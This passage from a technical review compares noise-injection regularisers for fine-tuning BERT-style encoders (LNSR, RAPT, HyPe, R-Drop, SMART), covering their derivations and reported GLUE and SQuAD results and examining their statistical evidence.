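$$(f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\Big[\|J\|^2+(f(x)-y)\operatorname{tr}H\Big].$$

(Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the last term, which does not affect the argument. The version that Rifai and colleagues give agrees with the one here.)

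The last term can be negative. If the model outputs 0.6 where the label is 1, and the function curves upwards, noise raises the average output towards the label. With $\|J\|^2=1$ and $\operatorname{tr}H=5$, the bracket is $1-0.4\times5=-1$, so noise lowers the loss and more curvature would lower it further.

Bishop showed that this term disappears at the best solution. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the best output for each input is the average of its possible labels, apart from a correction of order $\sigma^2$. The errors $f(x)-y$ then cancel on average, and only the Jacobian term remains. When the noise is small, training with noise therefore leads to the same function as training with a Tikhonov penalty.

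LNSR avoids the curvature term to leading order. Hua and colleagues present that term as a flaw, but the advantage of avoiding it is smaller than it sounds. The full noisy loss is an average of squared errors, so it can't be negative, and only the truncated expansion can decrease without limit. On a small task, the errors also become small by the end of training. Plain fine-tuning of BERT-large, for example, reached 95.89% training accuracy on RTE.

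The two methods differ more practically in classification. In the leading term that Camuto and colleagues derived, training on noisy states penalises the Jacobian of the label scores with a weight that depends on confidence. With two labels, the weight is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p=0.99$, so the smoothing mostly stops at high confidence. LNSR's penalty does not depend on confidence, so it continues to act on such examples.

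Rifai and colleagues compared input noise and an explicit Jacobian penalty on handwritten digits. On MNIST, the test error was 1.82% for a plain network, 1.33% with noisy inputs and 1.31% with the Jacobian penalty. On USPS, a smaller dataset, noise and the penalty both reached 4.85%, against 5.74% for the plain network. Bishop's result predicts this close match between noise and the penalty. Combining the two gave the lowest errors, 1.19% on MNIST and 4.6% on USPS.

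### A Jacobian penalty for text in 2016

Five years before LNSR, Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, tried a related penalty on sentiment classifiers. They used a convolutional network that condenses a text into one hidden vector $h$ of 384 numbers and applies a final linear layer $W$ and a softmax. Their penalty was the length of the gradient of the task loss $\ell$ with respect to $h$. For this network the gradient has a simple form,

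$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}=W^\top(p-y),$$

where $p$ holds the predicted label probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The penalty therefore acts on the last layer and on the size of the errors. It does not directly limit how far a changed word moves $h$, which is the kind of drift that LNSR penalises.

Li and colleagues tested the penalty by replacing up to 30% of the words in the test texts with a placeholder. With 30% replaced in film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the plain network scored 77.8%, the best dropout setting 78.2% and the best setting of the penalty 78.8%. When they trained on film reviews and tested on product reviews, the scores were 67.5%, 71.6% and 72.0% respectively, so dropout gave most of the benefit in that test. Computing the penalty requires second derivatives, but training this small network still took only 35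 to 40 minutes instead of 30. The extra work would be considerable for a model of BERT's size, and LNSR avoids it by measuring the effect of actual noise.

### Can a model shrink its hidden states instead?

LNSR measures absolute distance, so if a layer's states became half as long, the drift would halve and the penalty would fall to a quarter. A later layer could then double its weights and produce the same predictions, so the model would lower the penalty without becoming more stable. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) reports this kind of shift in scale between layers without any noise penalty. In networks trained to compress and reconstruct images, the weights of the first layer shrank while those of the second grew.

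Layer normalisation rescales each layer's output, so training cannot shorten the final state in proportion just by shrinking the output of the feed-forward part. It can still shorten the state by reducing the normalisation step's learned gains and the learned offsets added after them.

If the gains and offsets in one layer's final normalisation are halved, the layer's output halves too, but the next layer can undo the change. Doubling the weights that compute its attention queries and keys restores the attention pattern. Halving the offsets along the rest of the attention path halves the attention output, which then matches the scale of the state it is added to. The next normalisation removes the factor of two, so everything above it stays the same apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. BERT could therefore lower the penalty at every layer without changing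 its predictions.

Fine-tuning is probably too short for uniform shrinkage of the gains to reduce the penalty much. With the 2021 paper's optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00002, a single weight can move by at most about 0.03 over the 234 updates of an RTE run. If the gains start near 1, shrinking them uniformly could reduce the penalty by about 6%. Longer training or a higher learning rate would allow a larger reduction.

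Layer normalisation also doesn't stop the states of different texts from becoming more alike. If every text produced the same upper-layer state, there would be no drift. The task loss preserves the differences that the labels depend on, but not the others, and losing those would be a form of representational collapse. Neither LNSR paper reports the length of the hidden states or the distance between those of different texts.

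In *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, Rajput (2026) trained BERT on SST-2 with a similar penalty on the squared drift of selected encoder layers, limited relative to the task loss. Rajput then divided the average distance between texts of the same class by the average distance between the centres of the classes. Plain rescaling of the hidden states cannot change this ratio, so its fall from 0.496 to 0.354 shows that the penalty did more than shrink them. Accuracy fell by 0.69 points.

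It is less clear that the model became usefully more stable. Adding Gaussian noise to the plain model's embeddings raised the ratio only from 0.496 to 0.509, so the noise did little damage for LNSR to reduce. The improvement came mostly from tighter grouping of each class on clean text.

Rajput also compared how far BERT's sentence vector moved when a synonym replaced a word and when a comparable edit changed the meaning. The penalty cut drift under synonyms by 91%, from 0.0375 with plain fine-tuning to 0.0033. The ratio between the two kinds of drift fell only from 0.681 to 0.633, which implies that drift under changes of meaning also fell by about 91%. The model had become less sensitive to both kinds of edit, which could be because its vectors were shorter, because the vectors of different texts had become more alike, or both.

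### Results with BERT-large

Hua and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on four small GLUE tasks, with 25 random seeds for each method. They wrote their own version of SMART for the comparison. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across seeds on the development sets, and includes the in-manifold version from 2022.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | SMART | LNSR | In-manifold LNSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
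| RTE | 70.13 ± 1.84 | 72.23 ± 2.41 | 73.31 ± 1.55 | 74.33 ± 1.78 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 87.57 ± 0.92 | 87.86 ± 0.63 | 88.50 ± 0.56 | 87.92 ± 0.62 |
| CoLA | 60.54 ± 1.49 | 63.16 ± 1.17 | 63.35 ± 1.05 | 63.44 ± 1.01 |
| STS-B | 89.38 ± 0.53 | 90.11 ± 0.33 | 90.23 ± 0.31 | 90.32 ± 0.29 |

With 25 seeds, the gains over plain fine-tuning are much too large to be seed noise. The RTE gain of 3.18 points is more than six standard errors, though it amounts to only about nine of the 277 questions, and the MRPC gain to four of 408. The size of the CoLA gain is uncertain because the 2021 paper gives the plain fine-tuning score as 60.54 in one table and 61.56 in two others.

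The lead over SMART is less certain. It is nearly four standard errors on MRPC, but about two on RTE and about one or less on CoLA and STS-B.

Scores also varied less between seeds, which was one of the method's main aims. The standard deviation fell by about 40% on MRPC and STS-B. It fell by 16% on RTE, but a standard deviation estimated from 25 runs is uncertain by about 14%, so the RTE figures alone don't show that LNSR made training more stable.

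Hua and colleagues also report the gap between training and development accuracy as a sign of overfitting. With LNSR, the gap on RTE fell from 25.76 to 17.41 points, mostly because training accuracy fell by 5.17 points, from 95.89 to 90.72, while development accuracy rose by 3.18. On CoLA the gap fell by about six points, again mostly because the model fitted the training data less closely. On MRPC and STS-B it fell by less than a point. LNSR kept its advantage when they trained on 15%, 30% or 50% of the data for CoLA and STS-B.

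It made little difference which layer the noise was injected at. Every position tested gave better scores than plain fine-tuning, and the lower layers gave slightly higher and steadier scores. The researchers suggest that low injection works better because it affects more of the network. But moving the noise upwards also removes terms from the penalty, so if high positions work nearly as well, penalising every layer may not be essential. The papers don't include a direct test of this, which would use the same noise but penalise only the top layer.

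### RoBERTa and question answering

The 2022 paper repeats the GLUE experiments with RoBERTa-large, where the original method helps much less. A separate test varies the strength of the in-manifold noise. The last column shows the results of that test at the settings listed for the main experiment.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | LNSR | In-manifold LNSR | In-manifold LNSR, noise-strength test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
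| RTE | 80.99 ± 2.96 | 81.48 ± 1.49 | 82.92 ± 1.91 | 82.10 ± 0.79 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 88.51 ± 0.90 | 88.65 ± 0.86 | 90.25 ± 0.85 | 88.64 ± 0.70 |
| CoLA | 65.27 ± 1.95 | 65.32 ± 1.25 | 65.92 ± 1.47 | 65.63 ± 1.16 |
| STS-B | 91.29 ± 0.40 | 91.96 ± 0.17 | 92.03 ± 0.28 | 92.09 ± 0.19 |

Standard LNSR gains half a point or less on the first three tasks, well within seed noise, although the spread on RTE halves. Its gain on STS-B depends on which baseline is right, since plain fine-tuning scores 91.99 in the noise-strength test instead of 91.29. In-manifold LNSR gains 1.74 points on MRPC and 1.93 on RTE, but these gains shrink to 0.13 and 1.11 in the noise-strength test. No noise strength in that test scored above 88.89 on MRPC. Hua and colleagues do not explain the difference.

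The paper also tests question answering on SQuAD, where the model must mark the passage of a Wikipedia article that answers a question. Averaged over five seeds, RoBERTa-large marked exactly the right words for 88.47% of questions after plain fine-tuning, 88.71% with LNSR and 88.93% with the in-manifold version. It reached 88.86% with L²-SP, a simpler method that keeps the weights close to their pre-trained values. BERT-large scored 86.75% with plain fine-tuning, 86.88% with LNSR and 86.95% with the in-manifold version. The paper reports p-values of around $10^{-8}$ for LNSR on SQuAD, but its gains are less than two standard errors when calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Only the in-manifold gain for RoBERTa is clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

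To see whether the benefit carries over to other kinds of text, they tested the SQuAD-trained RoBERTa models on six other question sets, including film plots, school exams and biomedical articles. The average F1 score was 62.9 for plain fine-tuning, 63.6 for SMART, 63.5 for LNSR and 63.7 for in-manifold LNSR. All three methods helped a little, but their scores are too close to rank them. The clearest gain was on biomedical questions, where in-manifold LNSR scored 67.0 and plain fine-tuning scored 65.6.

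In all these experiments, "stability" means less variation between random seeds. Neither paper tests the models on misspelt or adversarially altered text, or measures how much hidden-layer noise still reaches the top layers after LNSR training. Hua and colleagues say they target random variation of the kind found in real data, not deliberate attacks, and they cite earlier work reporting that the two kinds of robustness conflict.

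## RAPT: noise in a randomly chosen layer

RAPT (Multi-Layer RAndom Perturbation Training) adds noise at a randomly chosen layer for each batch, whereas LNSR uses the same layer throughout training. Like R3F, RAPT penalises only the change in the model's predictions. Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues also trained a version with noise in the embeddings alone, so their paper is the most direct test so far of where to add the noise.

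### The algorithm

One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a whole number $r$ between 1 and a maximum, which is 3 in the main experiments.
2. For each text in the batch, draw Gaussian noise $\delta$ for every coordinate of every token's hidden state.
3. Rescale the noise so that its largest entry equals $\eta$:
$$\delta\leftarrow\eta\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_\infty}.$$
4. Run the model on the clean text, then run it again with the rescaled noise added to the output of layer $r$.
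5. Add the KL divergence between the two predictions to the task loss, with a weight of 1, and update the model.

The paper lists a noise variance of $10^{-5}$, but this number has no effect, and only $\eta$ sets the size of the noise. Doubling the standard deviation would double every entry, including the largest, so the division would cancel the change. The researchers tried $\eta$ values of 0.01, 1.5, 2, 2.3 and 2.5, and used 2 whenever they kept one value for all tasks.

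RAPT's largest entry is 2, which is 200,000 times SMART's limit of 0.00001 per coordinate. Random noise has to be larger than worst-case noise to have the same effect, as the calculation for R3F showed. Most of RAPT's entries are also well below 2. In the 128-token example from the SMART section, the largest draw is about 4.4 standard deviations from zero, so rescaling it to 2 gives the entries a standard deviation of $2/4.4\approx0.45$.

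The paper's word-similarity tables allow a rough estimate of how this compares with the hidden state itself. When the researchers added noise to a word's state at layer 2, its cosine similarity to other words typically fell to about 0.8 of its former value. Random noise is nearly at right angles to any given vector, so it mainly lengthens the state. If the noise is $s$ times as long as the state, similarities shrink by a factor of about

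$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}},$$

and a factor of 0.8 gives $s=0.75$. So the noise is about three-quarters as long as the state it disturbs, compared with 5% in LNSR. Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues write that they keep the noise small to preserve the meaning of the text, but that is hard to square with this number.

The estimate also shows that a reimplementation needs the division, although the paper's main text mentions only multiplying the noise by $\eta$. Without the division, each coordinate of the noise would have a standard deviation of only 0.006 at $\eta=2$, and the similarities would hardly have changed.

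Because $\eta$ is an absolute size, RAPT has the reverse of LNSR's scaling problem. The same noise would be relatively weaker if the hidden states had larger norms, so training could reduce the penalty by increasing the gains in layer normalisation. MNLI has about 160 times as many training examples as RTE, so there is much more time for this to happen. The paper doesn't report the norms of the hidden states before and after training.

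### Embeddings against intermediate layers

Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on eight GLUE tasks and averaged the results over five random seeds. For the last column below, they picked the best $\eta$ for each task.

| Score | Plain fine-tuning | SMART | RAPT, embeddings only | RAPT, layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average, development | 84.5 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| GLUE average, test | 81.1 | 81.6 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
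| MNLI matched, test | 84.2 | 85.0 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| QQP (duplicate questions, accuracy), test | 88.6 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?), test | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| STS-B (Pearson), test | 86.3 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| CoLA, test | 52.1 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 52.3 |
| MRPC (accuracy), test | 84.0 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| RTE, test | 67.9 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 68.0 |

The paper reports the highest average for RAPT on both the development sets and the test sets, but the two scores come from different versions of the method. The 85.1 on the development sets comes from adding noise to the intermediate layers, and the 81.9 on the test sets comes from adding it to the embeddings.

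The lead on the development sets comes entirely from RTE, MRPC and CoLA, since the small differences on the other five tasks cancel out. The lead on RTE is 1.1 points, or about three of its 277 questions. MRPC contributes the most because the paper's average counts its accuracy and F1 as separate scores. RTE would contribute the most under GLUE's official average, which counts each task once. The researchers also chose the range of layers using two development sets, one of which was MRPC's. On the test sets, the lead disappears on MRPC and reverses on RTE and CoLA.

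The paper doesn't report how much scores vary across seeds, but the standard deviations that Hua and colleagues measured for plain fine-tuning of BERT-large on RTE, MRPC, CoLA and STS-B can serve as a substitute. If we assume five seeds for each method and ignore the larger tasks, which vary little, the difference between two GLUE averages has a standard error of about 0.17 points. Before rounding, the intermediate layers lead by 0.25 points (1.5 standard errors) on the development sets and trail by 0.17 points (one standard error) on the test sets.

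The paper's results include another sign that these scores are noisy. RAPT with $\eta=2$ and RAPT with the best $\eta$ have identical development scores on RTE and CoLA, but their test scores differ by 0.6 and 1.2 points. These differences are larger than the gap between the embedding and intermediate versions on either test set.

More fine-tuning seeds would remove only part of the uncertainty. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish three sources of chance: the pre-training seed, the fine-tuning seed and the choice of test examples. Averaging over five fine-tuning runs reduces only the variation from the fine-tuning seed. A preference for certain layers could easily be specific to one pre-trained model, since another BERT might distribute functions across its layers differently.

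Sellam and colleagues pre-trained and released 25 versions of BERT-base, which differ in their initial weights and the order of the training data, to make such quirks visible. A proper test of RAPT would fine-tune each version twice, once with noise in the embeddings and once with noise in layers 1 to 3. It would then resample both the models and the test questions many times to see how often the difference between the two settings changes sign. Sellam and colleagues also published code for this resampling procedure, the Multi-Bootstrap.

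The experiment does not show that either position is better. It suggests that any true difference in the GLUE average is small, probably less than half a point, so the simpler embedding version is a reasonable default.

### Gains on the large tasks

The comparison with plain fine-tuning is much clearer. RAPT with noise in layers 1 to 3 gains 1.3 points on MNLI's matched test set, 0.9 on QNLI and 0.5 on QQP. Card and colleagues estimated that the smallest improvements these test sets would detect 80% of the time are 0.67, 0.55 and 0.11 points, respectively. They assumed a comparison with the best models of 2020, which made fewer mistakes than BERT-base, so the thresholds here should be somewhat higher. Scores also vary little between random seeds on large tasks. For RoBERTa-large, Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.16 points on QNLI and 0.07 on QQP.

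On the four small tasks, the same version gains between 0 and 0.5 points on the test sets. Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues point to "pronounced gains" on small datasets, but the RTE and STS-B scores they cite come from the embeddings-only version, and SMART does equally well on RTE. If the penalty worked mainly by preventing overfitting, the small tasks should have gained the most. Perhaps a few hundred updates are too few for the penalty to have much effect, or it helps for some other reason.

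### Which layers worked best

The researchers chose the range of layers by raising its upper limit step by step and comparing results on the development sets of MNLI and MRPC. Layers 1 to 3 did best. The paper shows these results only as curves.

This agrees with LNSR, where lower injection layers also had a slight advantage, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of each layer. Raising the maximum from 3 to 6 adds three layers to the pool and halves how often each of the first three gets noise. No run added noise only to layer 3, for instance, or only to layer 10. The norm of the hidden states can also differ between layers, so the same $\eta$ may disturb one layer mildly and another severely.

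Later work on text generators does not suggest that there is one best layer for adding noise. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning* ranked layers by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) to decide where to add it.

In *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), Mistral-7B got its best score on a set of hard reasoning tasks with noise in the three layers with the lowest SNR (45.84, against 44.34 without noise). Llama-1B did better at mathematics with noise in the layers with the highest SNR.

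### Does the noise add diversity?

Kanashiro Pereira and colleagues suggest that noise in several layers gives the model more diverse training examples. As evidence, they took a sentence pair from RTE about Mexican oil exports and listed the ten words whose vectors lay closest to "country".

SMART's list shared eight words with the plainly fine-tuned model's, while RAPT's shared only five. However, the lists for SMART and the plain model use embeddings, and RAPT's uses hidden states from layer 2, where attention has already mixed in the context. RAPT's list would probably differ from the plain model's even if RAPT had changed nothing, and there is no list from layer 2 of the plain model to serve as a control. RAPT's list was also made with noise added, and its list without noise shares six words with the plain model's.

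A second comparison uses the same vectors before and after the perturbation. SMART's tiny change left all ten neighbours of "country" in place. RAPT's noise replaced "province", "island" and "realms" with "cities", "global" and "territory". For "can", two of the ten neighbours changed.

Chance alone would produce this, because noise of this length not only shrinks every similarity but also shifts each one up or down by about 0.02 at random. Before the noise, the sixth to tenth neighbours of "country" all had similarities between 0.267 and 0.288, so a shift of that size is enough to reorder them. The four closest words, whose similarities were further apart, kept their order. The lists confirm that the noise is large, but they don't show whether variety affects accuracy. Comparing a run with noise only in layer 2 to one that switches between layers 1, 2 and 3 would test that more directly.

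The researchers also propose that intermediate layers tolerate noise better than embeddings do, because larger perturbations lowered accuracy with SMART and raised it with RAPT. But the two methods also differ in the type of perturbation, which is worst-case in SMART and random in RAPT. The version of RAPT that perturbs only the embeddings also did well, though the paper doesn't give its $\eta$.

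Two of RAPT's developers later found that embeddings can withstand large changes. In *単語埋め込みに効果的なノイズの検証* ("Examining effective noise for word embeddings"), Taya and Kobayashi (2022) moved each token's embedding halfway towards that of the most similar word in the vocabulary. This changed the embedding by about 30% of its length, compared with 0.003% for SMART. In a plot of BERT-base's states, SMART's effect was no longer visible at layer 2. On the ANLI test sets, averaged over six seeds, BERT-base scored 48.8 with plain fine-tuning, 49.1 with SMART and 49.5 with the halfway embeddings. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2, 56.5 and 56.2 respectively. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but the large change evidently did no harm.

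### Training time

The paper reports average training times of 69.6 minutes for plain fine-tuning, 86.7 for RAPT and 110.9 for SMART, but the times it lists for the eight tasks average 58.3, 77.8 and 99.5 minutes. RAPT takes 22% less time than SMART by either set of figures.

Most of the saving comes from skipping the gradient search. RAPT makes the same passes as R3F, so by the count given for R3F, a step takes the work of 6 forward passes, against 3 for plain fine-tuning and 9 for SMART without the proximal term. SMART's search could take less compute than this count assumes. According to JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, half the work of a backward pass goes to gradients for the weights and half to gradients for each layer's inputs. The search needs only the input gradients, so efficient code could bring SMART's total down to 8. Taya and Kobayashi count two extra forward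 passes and one extra backward pass for SMART, against one extra forward pass for their own method, because they treat the final backward pass through both predictions as one. They measured a saving of about 23%, close to RAPT's.

Based on the pass count, RAPT should take twice as long as plain fine-tuning, but the task times show it took only 1.3 times as long. Loading data, updating the weights and evaluating the model take the same time however many passes there are. If this fixed work took 39 minutes of the average run, and each forward pass in the count added 6.5 minutes, the three methods would take 58, 78 and 97 minutes, close to the measured times. But the passes would then account for only a third of plain fine-tuning's time, which seems low. QNLI doesn't fit this pattern either. Its times of 40, 80 and 102 minutes are close to what the pass count alone predicts, while on the other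 seven tasks RAPT added only 20% to 40%.

RAPT could use even less compute, though only slightly. The clean and noisy passes do the same work up to layer $r$, apart from dropout, but the published algorithm runs every layer twice. If the code reused the clean states and $r$ averaged 2, the second pass would cover only 10 of BERT-base's 12 layers, and total compute would fall from the equivalent of 6 forward passes to 5.5.

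## HyPe: noise in every layer without a penalty

HyPe, short for "hidden representation perturbation", adds noise to the input of every layer at once, whereas RAPT adds it to one layer per batch. HyPe has no penalty, so the model trains on the ordinary task loss alone. Yuan and colleagues switched off dropout in most of their experiments, which makes it hard to tell how much the noise contributed.

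### The algorithm and the size of the noise

The program draws new noise for each layer, sampling each coordinate separately from either a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ (HyPe-N) or the uniform distribution between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ (HyPe-U). It adds no noise at test time.

With batches of 16 texts, HyPe used about 11 GB of GPU memory, while R3F and the dropout-based method R-Drop each used 16 GB. Those two need more because they run each text through the model twice and store the intermediate results of both passes.

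The main experiments use a $\sigma$ of $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$. If the coordinates of a hidden state are around 1, noise of $10^{-5}$ changes the state by 0.001% of its length. LNSR's noise is 5% of the length, and RAPT's is roughly 75%.

Noise this small should have almost no direct effect. Averaged over the noise, the loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}H,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to all the perturbed states. Take a two-label model that gives both labels a probability of 0.5, and ignore the curvature of the label scores themselves. For noise of $10^{-5}$ to raise the loss by just 0.001, the model would have to be so sensitive that moving its hidden states by a total length of 0.001 in the worst direction would take the probability from 50% to 99.99%.

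Yuan and colleagues tried four sizes of Gaussian noise with BERT-large on STS-B, CoLA, MRPC and RTE. The average score was 80.54 with $\sigma=10^{-5}$, 80.04 with $10^{-4}$, 79.96 with $10^{-3}$ and 80.18 with $10^{-2}$. Plain fine-tuning scored 79.15. The direct effect of the noise should be a million times larger at the largest $\sigma$ than at the smallest, but the scores show no trend. This suggests that the gain comes from something the four settings share, and the obvious candidate is the missing dropout.

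### Dropout is a much larger noise

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, write dropout as

$$\tilde h=\frac1p\,\xi\odot h,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate, and each $\xi_j$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. With the usual $p=0.9$, a coordinate of 2 becomes 0 one time in ten and 2.22 the rest of the time, so its average is still 2.

Dropout's noise has a standard deviation of a third of the coordinate's size, so it disturbs large coordinates more than small ones, while HyPe's noise has the same standard deviation for all of them. Larger hidden states would therefore make the noise in HyPe and RAPT relatively weaker, but not the noise from dropout.

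At $\sigma=10^{-5}$, dropout changes a vector about 33,000 times as much as HyPe does. Replacing dropout with HyPe thus comes close to training without noise. Yuan and colleagues report three of the four combinations that would separate the two changes:

| BERT-large, average of four small tasks | Dropout on | Dropout off |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 79.15 | not reported |
| HyPe-N | 79.92 | 80.75 |

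Restoring dropout lowered HyPe's average by 0.83 points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that dropout and HyPe have partly the same effect, so combining them adds little. But the result would be the same if dropout hurt performance on these tasks and the added noise had little effect.

In the other comparison, with dropout on in both runs, the score is 0.77 points higher with noise. This could easily be chance, because each score averages three seeds and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 80.75 also uses the better of two noise sizes for each task, which gives HyPe an extra chance to score well. The full gain of 1.60 points is a little over two standard errors.

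The fourth combination would be easy to run because the code that Yuan and colleagues released has separate settings for the dropout rate and the noise size.

### R-Drop

R-Drop keeps dropout but penalises its effect. The program puts each text into the batch twice, and dropout removes different coordinates from the two copies. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two predictions, the loss is

$$\ell(p_1,y)+\ell(p_2,y)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[D_{KL}(p_1\|p_2)+D_{KL}(p_2\|p_1)\Big].$$

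Dropout trains many thinned-out versions of a model, but testing uses the full model. Liang and colleagues want to close this gap. For a linear model with a normalisation step, they prove that if the average divergence between two thinned versions is at most $\epsilon$, the full model's loss differs from the average loss of the thinned versions by at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$.

R-Drop raised the average score on eight GLUE tasks from 82.85 to 84.06 for BERT-base and from 88.93 to 89.73 for RoBERTa-large. For transformers trained from scratch on eight small translation tasks, it raised the average BLEU score from 32.44 to 34.68.

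If the two passes in R3F have different dropout, R3F is almost the same method as R-Drop. The main remaining difference is that R-Drop applies the task loss to both passes. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison on BERT-large, the two methods scored 80.52 and 80.60.

One of their experiments comes close to the missing run, plain fine-tuning without dropout. To combine HyPe with R-Drop, they turned dropout off and added HyPe's noise of $10^{-5}$ to both passes. With noise this small, the two predictions are nearly identical, and R-Drop's penalty on the difference between them is almost zero. This run scored 80.85 on BERT-large, slightly above both R-Drop and HyPe, so it seems that neither the noise nor the penalty was needed to reach this level.

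HyPe's lead over the other methods also depends on the model. With RoBERTa-large, HyPe-N averaged 83.27 and HyPe-U 83.70, behind R-Drop (84.47), R3F (83.94) and NoisyTune (83.93), which adds noise to the weights. The paper's ranking table covers only BERT, and the other methods' RoBERTa scores are in an appendix.

LNSR scores 78.85 in that ranking, below plain fine-tuning, but the comparison is unfair because its scores were taken from Hua and colleagues' paper, where the runs had a weaker baseline and a different metric for MRPC. Hua and colleagues also tested noise without a penalty and found little benefit.

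### Accuracy by amount of training data

| Model and data | Plain fine-tuning | HyPe-N | HyPe-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, four small tasks | 79.15 | 80.75 | 80.60 |
| RoBERTa-large, four small tasks | 82.81 | 83.27 | 83.70 |
| RoBERTa-large, 1,000 examples per task | 72.99 | 80.36 | 80.95 |
| RoBERTa-large, four large tasks | 92.21 | 92.38 | 92.43 |
| MNLI alone, all training data | 90.58 | 90.32 | 90.25 |

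The scores above are from the development sets. On GLUE's private test sets, HyPe-N gained 2.30 points over plain fine-tuning on the four small tasks with BERT and 1.17 with RoBERTa. HyPe-U gained 1.90 with BERT and 1.92 with RoBERTa. Nobody could tune on the private labels, so these results are the best evidence that adding noise and removing dropout together improve accuracy a little. The small loss on MNLI did not recur on the test set, where RoBERTa's matched score rose from 89.6 to 89.8 with HyPe-N.

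The gain of nearly 8 points with 1,000 examples is weaker evidence that HyPe prevents overfitting than its size suggests. Almost all of it comes from CoLA, RTE and MNLI, the tasks where plain fine-tuning was erratic, with standard deviations between 7 and 12 points over three seeds. MNLI also counts twice in the average because it has two development sets. On the other five tasks, HyPe-U gained an average of 0.7 points, mostly on QQP.

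*Fighting Randomness with Randomness* (Pecher, Cegin et al., 2024) also used 1,000 training examples per task, but with 20 seeds instead of three. It fine-tuned BERT-base on seven classification tasks and periodically added noise to the input embeddings. The average F1 score was 85.4 without noise and 85.3 with it. Plain fine-tuning was already stable, with a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points on any task, so there were hardly any failed runs to prevent. The noise went only into the embeddings and the model was smaller, so the experiment doesn't test HyPe itself.

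### Failed runs behind the largest gains

The biggest improvements on full datasets came with XLNet and ELECTRA, which are similar in size to BERT-large but pre-trained differently. HyPe-N raised XLNet's average on the four small tasks from 72.57 to 83.02 and ELECTRA's from 80.13 to 85.93. The paper's text gives the XLNet gain as 7.45 points, but the scores in its table differ by 10.45.

Nearly all of ELECTRA's gain comes from CoLA, where plain fine-tuning scored 46.41 with a standard deviation of 32.83. These figures are consistent with one failed run that scored 0, no better than guessing, and two good runs that averaged about 69.6. HyPe-N averaged 68.88 on this task, so the two successful plain runs were probably slightly better than HyPe. On the other three tasks, HyPe-N improved scores by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

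XLNet follows the same pattern. On CoLA it scored 30.91 with a standard deviation of 24.99. On RTE it averaged 75.57 with a standard deviation of 11.63, which would fit two runs near 84 and one near 59. HyPe-N averaged 83.15 on RTE.

Preventing failed runs would be useful, but three seeds are too few to show that HyPe does so. If a third of all runs failed whatever the method, three runs in a row would still succeed 30% of the time. HyPe-U also appears to have had a bad run with ELECTRA on CoLA, where it scored 51.01 with a standard deviation of 25.34.

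HyPe's gains are small when the baseline is more reliable. Plain fine-tuning of DeBERTa, another encoder, initially gave poor results, so Yuan and colleagues doubled the training time and, for three of the four tasks, started from versions already fine-tuned on MNLI. HyPe then added 0.72 points for the base model, 0.29 for the large one, and 0.63 and 0.39 for the two largest.

### Where the noise goes

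Yuan and colleagues also restricted the noise to some of BERT-large's 24 layers. With $\sigma=10^{-5}$, the average was 79.92 with noise in the lower 12 layers, 80.22 in the upper 12 and 80.54 in all of them. They conclude that noise helps more in the upper layers than in the lower ones, and that adding it to more layers helps further. LNSR and RAPT, by contrast, worked slightly better with lower layers.

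None of these differences is larger than the standard error of about 0.7 points. Noise added in the lower layers also passes through the upper ones, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two halves. Adding noise between the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer gave 79.88 on its own and 80.21 when combined with the usual noise.

### Transfer to other datasets

Yuan and colleagues tested whether HyPe helps with unfamiliar text. They trained RoBERTa-large on 5,000 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, then tested it on several datasets without further training. SNLI's sentences come from image captions. The test datasets included SICK, which has pairs of simple descriptive sentences, and SciTail, which has science questions.

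The datasets have different labels, so the researchers merged "contradiction" with "neutral". The model only had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, or, for QQP, whether two questions are duplicates. On SNLI and MNLI, always answering "no" would score about 67%.

| Test data | Trained on SNLI: plain | HyPe-N | HyPe-U | Trained on MNLI: plain | HyPe-N | HyPe-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
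| SNLI | 92.99 | 93.60 | 93.49 | 90.67 | 91.30 | 90.77 |
| MNLI, matched | 86.66 | 87.63 | 87.40 | 89.91 | 90.42 | 90.01 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 87.28 | 88.44 | 88.03 | 90.73 | 91.12 | 90.82 |
| SICK | 87.74 | 89.09 | 90.30 | 90.30 | 89.76 | 89.16 |
| SciTail | 79.58 | 80.71 | 80.83 | 80.04 | 81.40 | 80.44 |
| QQP | 74.12 | 75.12 | 74.90 | 75.84 | 76.22 | 76.04 |

With HyPe, the SNLI-trained models improved on every other dataset, usually by about a point, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 points on SNLI. This pattern is expected if HyPe reduces reliance on quirks of the training data. MNLI and QQP each have thousands of test examples, so the choice of examples has little effect on the gains there. The paper doesn't report how much the results of this experiment vary across random seeds.

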